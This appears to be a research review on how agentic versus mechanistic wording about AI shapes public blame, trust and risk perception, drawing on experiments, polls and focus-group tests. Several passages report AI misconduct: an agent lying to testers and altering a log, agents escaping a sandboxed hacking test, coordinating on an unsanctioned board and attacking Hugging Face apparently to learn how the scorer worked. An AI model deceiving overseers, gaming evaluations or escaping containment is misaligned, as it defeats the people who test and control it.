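Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank, argues that agentic language in policy obscures who is responsible. People choose an AI system's training data, its objectives and the situations in which others will use it. The phrase "AI makes a decision" conflates the system's output with somebody's choice to act on it. This makes the result look like the machine's own judgement and hides the company's choices. Companies have little reason to object, since autonomy helps sell their products and responsibility seems more ambiguous if the system "decided".

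The commentary therefore recommends that laws use "decide" only for people and institutions, and name those involved. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a rule could specify which contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm, who developed it and what thresholds apply.

As advice on drafting laws, the argument doesn't depend on psychology. A statute that says "AI verifies identity" doesn't specify who must test the system, however its readers feel about AI. But the argument also makes an empirical assumption, that agentic language leads people to see companies as less responsible. The research Brookings describes concerns trust, reliance and emotional attachment, not blame.

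People can blame an AI more without blaming the company behind it less. If a dog bites a child, hearing that the dog was vicious makes people more afraid of it and also angrier with the owner who let it off the lead. Similarly, saying "the agent lied to its testers and then altered the log" could make a company that later releases the agent look more reckless than saying "the system produced a report with an incorrect status".

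Whether an experiment can detect this depends on how it asks about blame. Jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study had to make their percentages add up to 100, so any fault they gave the AI had to come from someone else. When people rate the AI and the human on separate scales, both ratings can rise. In Carro and Lagnado's story about a user who asks for money and an AI that chooses to hack, the average blame ratings for the user and the AI add up to 123 out of a possible 200.

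The evidence about developers mostly favours the reply. People held the technologist in the art story more responsible when the AI was presented as an agent, and they held the company behind Dr. A.I. no less responsible on average. Carro and Lagnado's participants saw the developer as a major cause but still held the AI responsible too. The worry is better founded for people who use an AI. The human artist was held less responsible, and Kneer reports that he and Stuart found people less inclined to blame those who use robots to do harm. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who perceived a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. This suggests that the bank that relies on an AI to refuse loans has more to gain from saying "the AI decided" than the company that built it. But hardly any of these studies kept the facts the same, so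 the pattern could have more to do with who did what than with how the stories described it.

Removing the AI as the subject also has risks. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that when people blame an AI less, they will shift some of that blame to users and victims. A mechanistic sentence also need not mention anyone. "A false report appeared during the test" has the same form as "the candle toppled", the kind of wording that led people to put more of the blame on chance. To direct attention to the company, a writer has to mention it, as in "The company trained the system to score well with graders, and during a test it filed a false report."

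## Does seeing AI as humanlike raise or lower trust in it?

The effect on trust depends on which human qualities people see in the AI. People who think a chatbot is intelligent follow its advice more often, while people who think it has feelings follow it slightly less often. Giving an AI a human name, face or voice does not reliably raise trust. These features made people calmer in a simulated self-driving car in 2014, but two much larger experiments published in 2026 found no direct effect on trust in a chatbot.

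Two lines of research seem to conflict. Readers of the Corion stories saw AI as slightly more harmful when the assistant acted on its own. Yet companies give their assistants names and friendly voices to put customers at ease, and many studies suggest this works. If people fear machines that seem to have minds, a talking car should make its driver nervous.

### A car named Iris

*The mind in the machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features. The experiment put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter read out a script about its features and what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered the script.

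Iris got higher ratings than the unnamed self-driving car for how smart it was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route (d = 0.65). During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participants' car. The researchers took calmness as a sign of trust, so they measured heart rates and had students rate how startled each person looked on video. People in Iris stayed calmer than people in the unnamed car (d = 0.68), but the trust they reported was not significantly higher (p = 0.14). Combining the measures of calmness and reported trust gave a d of 0.48.

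With about 33 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to large. The two signs of calmness correlated only weakly (0.28). A pleasant voice might also relax people without changing their opinion of the car's driving.

The experiment is more useful for its definition of trust as confidence that the car would do its job. Someone who thinks a car can anticipate events and plan a route has a reason to trust it to drive. Waytz and colleagues predicted that, by the same logic, a "warbot" built to kill would seem more lethal if it appeared able to think and plan. They did not test this, but it partly resolves the conflict, because if a mind makes a machine seem better at its job, whether people find that reassuring will depend on the job.

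The team also measured blame for the crash by combining ratings of how far the car, its designers and the company were responsible and deserved punishment. People blamed this group more when the car drove itself than when they drove, but less with Iris than with the unnamed car (d = 0.44). This is one of the few results in which a humanlike presentation may have protected a company, but the score doesn't separate the company from the car. The other vehicle had also clearly caused the crash, so people may simply have been giving a competent driver the benefit of the doubt.

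### A financial adviser named David

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people from Prolific ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a friendly, chatty style or a distant, procedural one. Each participant saw one of the eight possible combinations.

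After the chatbot recommended an investment, participants rated how humanlike it seemed and how risky it would be to follow its advice. They also rated their cognitive trust, the belief that an adviser is competent and reliable, and their affective trust, the feeling that it is warm and means well.

The friendly style made the chatbot seem more human by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photo did so by 0.20 points. The name made no difference to how human it seemed. None of the designs reliably changed either kind of trust.

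The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of design on trust, because the designs barely changed how human the chatbot seemed. The most humanlike design scored only 0.57 points higher than the most machine-like. Each point of humanlikeness went with 0.22 points more cognitive trust, so the expected gain in trust was 0.57 × 0.22, or about 0.13 points. That is roughly 0.14 standard deviations, and with about 157 people per design, the experiment would usually have missed an effect that small.

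The paper's main results come from a different analysis, which relates each person's rating of humanlikeness to their trust and perceived risk. These results are correlations, so a general liking for chatbots could explain them, as it could in the AIMS survey. The table uses Reani and colleagues' coefficients to break down the link between humanlikeness and perceived risk. Each figure is the change in perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, associated with a one-point rise in humanlikeness.

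| Path | Calculation | Change in perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | 0.218 × −0.359 | −0.078 |
| Through affective trust | 0.401 × 0.105 | +0.042 |
| Direct | – | +0.120 |
| Total | – | +0.084 |

People who found the chatbot humanlike tended to think it more competent, and people who thought it competent saw less risk in its advice. The paper emphasises this reduction in risk, but the other two paths outweigh it, so people who found the chatbot more humanlike saw slightly *more* risk overall. The abstract also says that humanlikeness reduces perceived risk by increasing affective trust. The results don't support this, since affective trust went with slightly higher perceived risk in some models and had no significant link with it in others.

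### What financial knowledge changed

Participants rated their own knowledge of finance, and the path through cognitive trust was weaker among those who claimed to know more. For people one standard deviation below the average, each point of humanlikeness went with a reduction of 0.093 points in perceived risk along that path. For people one standard deviation above it, the reduction was 0.060. (The abstract describes the indirect effect as positive for knowledgeable people, but the results show it as negative for them too.)

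The direct link between humanlikeness and higher perceived risk seemed to grow with financial knowledge, from 0.042 points at the low level (not significant) to 0.161 at the high level. Adding the two paths gives about −0.05 for people who knew little about finance and +0.10 for people who knew a lot. These totals suggest, but do not establish, that humanlike AI reassures novices and worries experts.

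That conclusion would be premature. The growth in the direct link is statistically significant in some of the paper's models but not in others. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly gave higher ratings for humanlikeness, both kinds of trust, and risk. The same pattern would appear if some people tend to choose high ratings on every scale. Also, people who understand bonds may not understand chatbots.

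### Describing a product in human terms

Readers of a press release or news story get only a description of a product, not the experience of talking to Iris or David. Inie and colleagues tested whether humanlike descriptions increase trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two personal assistants, and wrote a humanlike and a mechanistic pitch of under 80 words for each product. In each pair they saw, the 954 participants read a humanlike pitch for one product and a mechanistic pitch for the other. They then made one or both of two choices: which product they would trust more as a user, and which they thought would give its users better output.

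Participants picked the humanlike version in 51.0% of 4,985 choices about personal trust and 50.9% of 4,968 choices about output. The average effect was close to zero, since each version would be picked about half the time if the language made no difference.

The average doesn't show some differences between products. In the first of the study's two rounds, the drone pitches used verbs of agency, such as *monitor* and *choose*, and participants picked the humanlike versions only 43% of the time when asked about personal trust. In the second round, the pitches for personal assistants and recommendation systems used verbs of agency, and participants picked the humanlike versions 55% of the time. These results fit the idea that agency sounds helpful in an assistant and worrying in a drone, but they are only weak evidence because the researchers made many such comparisons and neither difference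 was significant when they asked about output.

Participants' comments reveal two problems with the method. Some people distrusted both products and chose "the lesser of two evils", so the experiment could not detect whether a description made people more or less trusting of AI in general. Others didn't realise that the mechanistic pitches described the same technology. One participant chose a legal product because "this one doesn't use neural networks", although it did, and the pitch just called them "weighted networks". Another pitch replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and someone who chose that product said they would trust it with their data more than any AI. A mechanistic description can therefore gain trust unintentionally by hiding what the product is.

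Humanlike descriptions may also fail to raise trust because they don't make readers attribute more of a mind to AI. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 participants news stories that used either humanlike or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor had no effect on the mental capacities they ascribed to language models. Participants already rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below adults. The study directly tests whether descriptions change how readers see AI, which is the first step in changing their opinions of it. However, it is a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than a full paper.

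### Precise machines and warm ones

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports one experiment on reading about a chatbot and another on talking to one. Both used a German online panel.

In the first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that gave patients better answers than doctors did. The article stressed either the progress this represented or its risks. It described the chatbot as machine-like (precise and objective), as humanlike (warm and empathetic), or in neither way. Participants then rated their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale.

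The paper reports that machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points compared with no such wording. Humanlike wording raised it by 0.28 points, but this effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Both figures apply only to the article about risks, because the statistical model lets the effect of wording differ between the two articles. To get the effects for the article about progress, one has to add the model's interaction terms, −0.48 and −0.40, to these figures.

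| Effect on trust in the AI | Article about risks | Article about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like wording | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Humanlike wording | +0.28 | −0.12 |

Machine-like wording raised trust only when people were reading about risks, and Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that it reassured them. It did not raise trust further among readers of the article about progress, although the researchers write in their abstract that progress framing raised trust and that machine-like wording "further improved" it. The result gives some support to the idea that wording matters more in texts about danger.

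The study provides less evidence on whether mechanistic language wins more trust than humanlike language. The gap between the two wordings in the article about risks was 0.20 points, which could easily be chance with about 144 readers per version. The study also uses "machine-like" in an unusual sense, to mean precise and objective. Those words praise a chatbot's performance, unlike a mechanistic account of how training led it to give wrong answers.

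In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. The bot was either Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm manner, or InfoBot, which had a chip icon and kept to concise facts. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai than with InfoBot, by 0.54 points, but they did not trust it more. Trust in Kai was 0.15 points lower, a difference that was not significant.

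Silva Luna and colleagues explain this with two effects that cancel out. Kai gave people a stronger sense of being with someone, and people who had that sense trusted the chatbot more, which accounts for an estimated gain of 0.26 points. Something else about Kai, which the study doesn't identify, lowered trust by at least as much. People may prefer a factual manner when they want facts.

It is hard to say why machine-like presentation helped in the article but not in the chat. The two experiments differed in topic as well as format, and only the first had a group without either kind of cue. Many participants may also have answered carelessly. The team had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three-quarters of the sample, so they adopted a looser rule before analysing the data.

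Neither this study nor the one on product pitches suggests that knowledge makes people less susceptible to humanlike presentation. Preferences for humanlike pitches did not vary with computer knowledge. In Germany, people with more "AI competence" trusted AI more, but the wording and design affected them about as much as they affected others. The competence measure partly reflects enthusiasm, though, because it combines AI literacy with use of AI and a favourable attitude towards it.

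### Intelligence and feelings

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured trust by whether people followed advice. They asked 410 US adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them ChatGPT's supposed answer and let them change their own. The advice came from earlier participants, so it was right only about 62% of the time, as often as the people receiving it. When it contradicted their first answer, they switched 58% of the time, which left their overall accuracy about the same.

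Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. Ten of these, such as reasoning, planning and deciding, formed a group that the researchers call intelligence, which is close to what Gray and colleagues called Agency. The other ten, feelings such as fear, pleasure and guilt, formed a second group called experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

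People who saw ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who saw almost no capacity for feeling in it, each extra 10 points in their rating of its intelligence went with taking its advice about 3 percentage points more often. People who saw more capacity for feeling in it tended to take its advice less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users may think an emotional AI would be volatile or biased, but that feelings might count in its favour on questions about relationships.

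The study also found that people who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10). A researcher who asked only about trust would have concluded that seeing consciousness in AI makes people rely on it more.

These findings are all correlational, and enthusiasm for AI could again raise both perceived intelligence and advice-taking. But enthusiasm would presumably raise ratings of experience too, so it can't easily explain why advice-taking rises with perceived intelligence but falls with perceived experience.

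### Good at its job, or acting on its own

Neither humanlike design nor humanlike description reliably raised trust in the recent experiments, so the difference between them explains less of the original puzzle than one might expect. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a robust positive effect of humanlike design across many kinds of robots and other artificial agents, so design probably helps in some settings. But the evidence that a friendly chatbot makes people feel safe is largely correlational.

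A better explanation is that perceived agency combines skill with a tendency to pursue one's own goals. The AIMS survey found the same split, with analytical thinking in one group of capacities and power-seeking in another. Iris could anticipate traffic and plan a route, but it still served the driver. Corion abandoned its calculations to read about the wind. Both were "autonomous", but people said they trusted the unnamed self-driving car much *more* than the ordinary one (d = 0.98), whereas Corion's autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful.

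The questions also concerned different risks. Reani and colleagues asked about the risk to the user of following one piece of investment advice. The Corion questions were about harm from AI to people in general, including future generations. Someone can expect good advice from a chatbot today and also fear what later AI systems will do to society, without contradiction.

An older experiment by Kim and McGill, which Reani and colleagues describe, suggests that a person's sense of control also matters. Human eyes on a gambling machine made it seem riskier to people who felt they had little power and less risky to people who felt they had a lot. If people react to AI in the same way, humanlike features could reassure a customer who can close the app and alarm someone who has no say in how a company or government uses AI. None of the AI experiments tested this.

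### Trusting a product and fearing a loss of control

To measure trust, Waytz and colleagues asked people, among other questions, how willing they were to give up control to the car. Drivers in the simulator turned the self-driving features on with buttons on the steering wheel. Someone could be happy to hand over the driving on those terms and still be terrified of a car that ignored the buttons, which is the kind of situation that warnings about loss of control are about.

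Confidence in an AI's abilities can even make such warnings more persuasive, since an AI that seems incompetent also seems unlikely to escape human control. Someone who reads about the database test might gain respect for the agent's technical skill but have no faith in its reports. If asked only how much they trust the agent, they would have to average the two.

The AIMS supplement did find that trust and fear are related. But it measured trust in AI as a whole, and even that accounted for only about 18% of the differences in perceived risk. Trust in a single product should predict fears about AI's future less well. So the finding that people chose humanlike pitches about half the time is weak evidence about whether saying "the agent lied" makes people more afraid of losing control.

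To learn whether seeing AI as humanlike raises or lowers trust in it, researchers would have to ask participants about trust. After reading about the database test, participants could say whether they would let the agent copy a database, whether they would believe its report, and whether they think the testers could stop it.

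## Which messages about AI risk move the public, and does a threatening agent help?

Headlines about AI catastrophe make people a little more worried about catastrophe. But when people have to choose between messages, they find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction. Nobody has shown whether presenting the AI itself as the threat helps, because messages that do so also differ from the others in subject, how bad the outcome is, or whether it has already happened.

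### Topic and agency come mixed together

Most message tests compare topics. One message warns of extinction, another warns of unemployment, and the researchers see which does better. It is tempting to treat this as a test of agency, because in most stories about extinction the AI escapes human control, while in most stories about unemployment an employer buys some software. But a writer can describe either danger in either way, as in these invented messages:

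| | Agentic | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | AI is coming for your job. | Companies are replacing their staff with software. |
| Loss of control | AI could decide to stop us from shutting it down. | Companies are training systems that may keep running after an operator enters the command to stop. |

A test of whether it helps to describe AI as an agent would compare two messages about the same danger, one that describes AI that way and one that doesn't. If "Companies are replacing their staff with software" beats "AI could decide to stop us from shutting it down", the reason may be that people care more about work or think unemployment is more likely. The comparison can't show whether they also dislike talk of machines deciding things.

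### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested the common complaint that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Three groups saw five headlines each, with the opening lines of the articles. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's about immediate harms and the third's about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

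The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers. "n.s." marks effects that were not significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Effect of the existential headlines on | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (n.s.) |
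| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurred | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6% of its width. On the ten-point scale, the effect was only about 3% of the width. There is little sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. The only result suggesting distraction, the fall of 0.42 in Experiment 2, just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Experiment 3, where people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

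Hoes and Gilardi define the existential narrative as one in which AI systems "could elude human control", so the AI is the threatening actor. Their examples of immediate risks are biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, most of which involve people using AI badly. The two sets of headlines therefore differ in who does the harm, but also in how severe, immediate and well documented the harm is. The effects in the table come from comparing existential headlines with no headlines. A mechanistic account of the same catastrophe might have worried people just as much.

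In Experiment 1, the existential headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, although they weren't about immediate harm. This only hints that a story about runaway machines makes people think worse of AI in general, because the evidence weakened in Experiment 3. If it does, some of the story's effect probably doesn't depend on the machine running away.

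The researchers also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and, in Experiment 2, for AI policies. Their article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it offers no evidence that the headlines made anyone want more regulation.

### When people have to choose

The extinction message did worst in a survey that tested messages about AI risk against each other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, which covered 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. It was a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

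The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They compared the messages using maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times on average, in varying combinations.

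Messages about jobs ranked first. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to the next. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score. The abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", and *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary on the Centre for Future Generations' website, repeats this. But in the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

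MaxDiff measures only how messages compare with each other. Someone who finds all four messages on the screen alarming still has to call one the least compelling. Extinction can therefore come last in this test and still make people more worried, as it did in the headline experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues' test shows that existential risk is a less effective theme than jobs or children, but it does not establish their conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". They also did not measure whether any message changed people's opinions.

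Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so its rank partly reflects how well those messages were written. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning that respondents picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The therapist line presents the AI as acting on a person, but it is also first-person storytelling, which did worse than plain statements of risk on the jobs and children themes too.

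The survey's closest comparison of agents is between existential risk and weapons of mass destruction. Both involve death on a huge scale, but with weapons the attacker is normally a person using AI, while in extinction stories it is often the AI itself. The weapons messages did better. A human villain may be more persuasive than a machine, but people also already know what a nuclear bomb does, and the researchers suspect that news about global security raised the score. The weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

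Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction fails to engage people: they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. None of the three involves agency, since a mechanistic description of human extinction is still about death, dependent on rapid progress in AI, and remote from daily life. If these explanations are right, extinction would have come last however the messages described the AI, so we can't judge agentic wording by extinction's low score.

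### An hour on extinction

A single sentence may be a poor way to present an unfamiliar danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event where people spent about an hour on the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

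Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. This shift overstates the overall change, since 61% gave the same answer both times, 33% gave a higher one and 7% a lower one. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

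People who had heard only a little about the subject moved by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. This may mean a full argument can persuade people whom a slogan would not. But these newcomers were unusual, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Even before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 70% of US voters agreed in a 2023 poll.

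The survey had no control group. It was anonymous, but some attendees may still have given higher estimates because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to. The paper's two authors were the speaker and the person who led the conversation. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. The ratio measures how unlikely it is that 29 people would move up and only 6 down if both directions were equally likely, but it is not evidence of why they moved.

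A pilot study that Wilson describes on the Effective Altruism Forum has a similar problem. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of readers were at least moderately more worried about an AI catastrophe than before, and 56% were at least moderately more in favour of federal rules for AI. The article used an analogy by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. The adult represents the AI and has their own motives, which makes the description highly agentic. It would be useful to know how a second group would react to an explanation of the same risk without characters.

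### Most people already agree

Messages about losing control of AI may have little effect on support for regulation because support is already so high. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters in which 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. In the same poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

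These figures are probably somewhat inflated. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and the one about Congress combines two claims. The off-switch question also mentions no downsides. The AI Policy Institute designed and ran the poll itself, using online panels that people had chosen to join, and weighted the answers to match the population. Still, support was high when people had to choose between policies, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions about federal oversight, five of which offered a lighter-touch alternative.

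The 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. The standards were meant to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, so the poll can't distinguish voters who feared terrorists from voters who feared the AI itself.

It does show how much the alternative matters. When the only other choice was data centres without AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban new data centres in their area. When the other choice was data centres with safety rules and job protections, only 38% wanted the ban, although the researchers described it in exactly the same words. Changing the alternative moved opinion by 19 points, far more than any experiment on agentic wording has.

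People still give AI low priority. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. An alarming story could therefore make regulation feel more urgent even if it doesn't change how many people support it. The Corion experiments measured perceived harm and support for bans, so they would have missed an effect on urgency.

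### Terminators and Siri

An AI that turns on people reminds audiences of films, and it isn't clear whether this helps. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that films help people imagine losing control of AI but also make the danger look like something from a superhero story. People can also use the comparison to dismiss the subject. When Hoes announced the headline experiments on social media, she called existential risk "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the experiments' finding but calls the label "totally inappropriate".

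In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures of film villains change the effect of a message about AI. In March 2020, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults, with funding from the Charles Koch Foundation. Some participants read a sentence about how AI could improve lives, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both and some read neither. Participants also saw one of three sets of pictures, or none. One set showed an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, and another showed two friendly-looking household robots. The third showed a robot from the *Terminator* films, the logo of Skynet (the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in those films) and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* series. Everyone then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the team combined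 into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the warning (d = 0.17). Neither differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who read no extra sentence. The pictures made no reliable difference on average, but their effect depended on the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning and saw the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the Echo and Siri.

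The warning averaged 2.41 overall, so people who read it with other pictures, or with none, must have averaged about 2.5. Adding pictures of Skynet and Ultron to the same sentence was therefore associated with a drop of about a quarter of a point, or a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Of all the message tests, this comes closest to adding a threatening agent without changing the text. The estimate is probably too high because it comes from the lowest of 16 combinations, and the lowest score is usually low partly by chance. The pictures also did more than add an agent, since a metal skeleton is frightening for other reasons.

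The pictures of villains didn't make people dismiss the warning. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that pictures reinforce a text when both convey the same message, and that people who saw the pictures without a text may not have known what to conclude from them. Brewer (2022) later found that watching science fiction was related to changes in people's support for AI only under certain conditions.

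The experiment had no mechanistic version for comparison. Every participant first read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". The experiment also took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when many people knew AI mainly from films and voice assistants.

### An AI that did escape

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in gave campaigners a real example of a story that had previously existed only in films. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them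 had joined the attack.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the story worked as part of a message. Engagious, a US message-testing firm, played scripts about AI risk in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

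In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident. The new script had four steps:

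1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, with an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems: people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Proposed rules, such as government testing, mandatory reports of incidents and a "kill switch".

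Engagious reports that the incident had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed implausible in July now seemed real.

Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the score of any message, so it is unclear how large "sizable" is. Nor does it say who paid for the research. The firm evidently wanted to find a persuasive case for regulation, since it presents its main result as "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". It also tested an opposing script about the benefits of AI, which it describes as full of weak arguments. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* offers some outside support for that description, at least. It asked American voters about quotations on AI, and only 38% agreed with the most popular positive one, by Altman.

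Engagious also changed other things between the two rounds. It replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one about dehumanisation, which scored better. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, and participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek* in response. Admitting the resemblance may have made the script more credible regardless of what followed. The incident is still the most likely reason for the change, because it replaced the argument that conservatives had rejected, but no group heard the new script without it.

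These results can be reconciled with the Seismic survey, which tested messages about extinction on their own against messages about jobs. The Engagious script began with jobs and children and raised extinction two steps later, after an example. Engagious had expected to need to start with familiar concerns to gain credibility for unfamiliar ones. It never tested the incident without that introduction, so it is unclear whether the order matters.

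In the first round, participants supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific rules to "more regulation" as a general idea.

### Was it the agent that persuaded people?

The second script succeeded with a threatening agent, an AI that escapes, hacks and deceives. But the first script apparently warned of the same future catastrophes, and conservatives remained unconvinced. The main difference was that the second script included an example of something that had already happened. If anything, this suggests that a threatening agent isn't enough when the audience thinks it's made up.

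Engagious may already have better evidence. The list of future problems includes both people using AI to do harm and AI doing harm by itself. Both are hypothetical catastrophes, and the same audience heard about both. If the firm published the dial readings for each, readers could see whether attention or agreement rose when the AI caused the harm by itself. The order of the items would complicate the comparison, but it would still be closer to a test of agency than anything in the Seismic survey.

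The incident itself also permits more than one description. A mechanistic version of the second step might read:

> In July, OpenAI ran a hacking test and failed to contain it. Commands that its software generated during the test gave it access to another company's systems.

In this version, the incident is still real and alarming, but the company is at fault and the software has no intentions. An audience that distrusts technology executives might respond to it at least as strongly.

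A detailed agentic account might be less frightening than a brief one. People who hear that an AI escaped and deceived its makers may assume that it wanted freedom or power. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. This explanation is still agentic, but the goal it describes is closer to that of the agent in the database test, which wanted to pass, than to Skynet's. METR published its account on 26 August, six days after the last focus group, and nobody has tested whether that motive reassures people or unsettles them further.

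### Real incidents and hypothetical ones

A real incident probably persuades people differently from a hypothetical story. People who hear a hypothetical story have to accept that the event could happen, usually on the word of an expert or an executive. A real incident largely removes the need for that trust, which may be why it mattered most for the conservatives in the focus groups. News that AI agents have broken out of a test environment is also evidence that it could happen again, however the speaker phrases it, so adding an incident to a message is a content manipulation.

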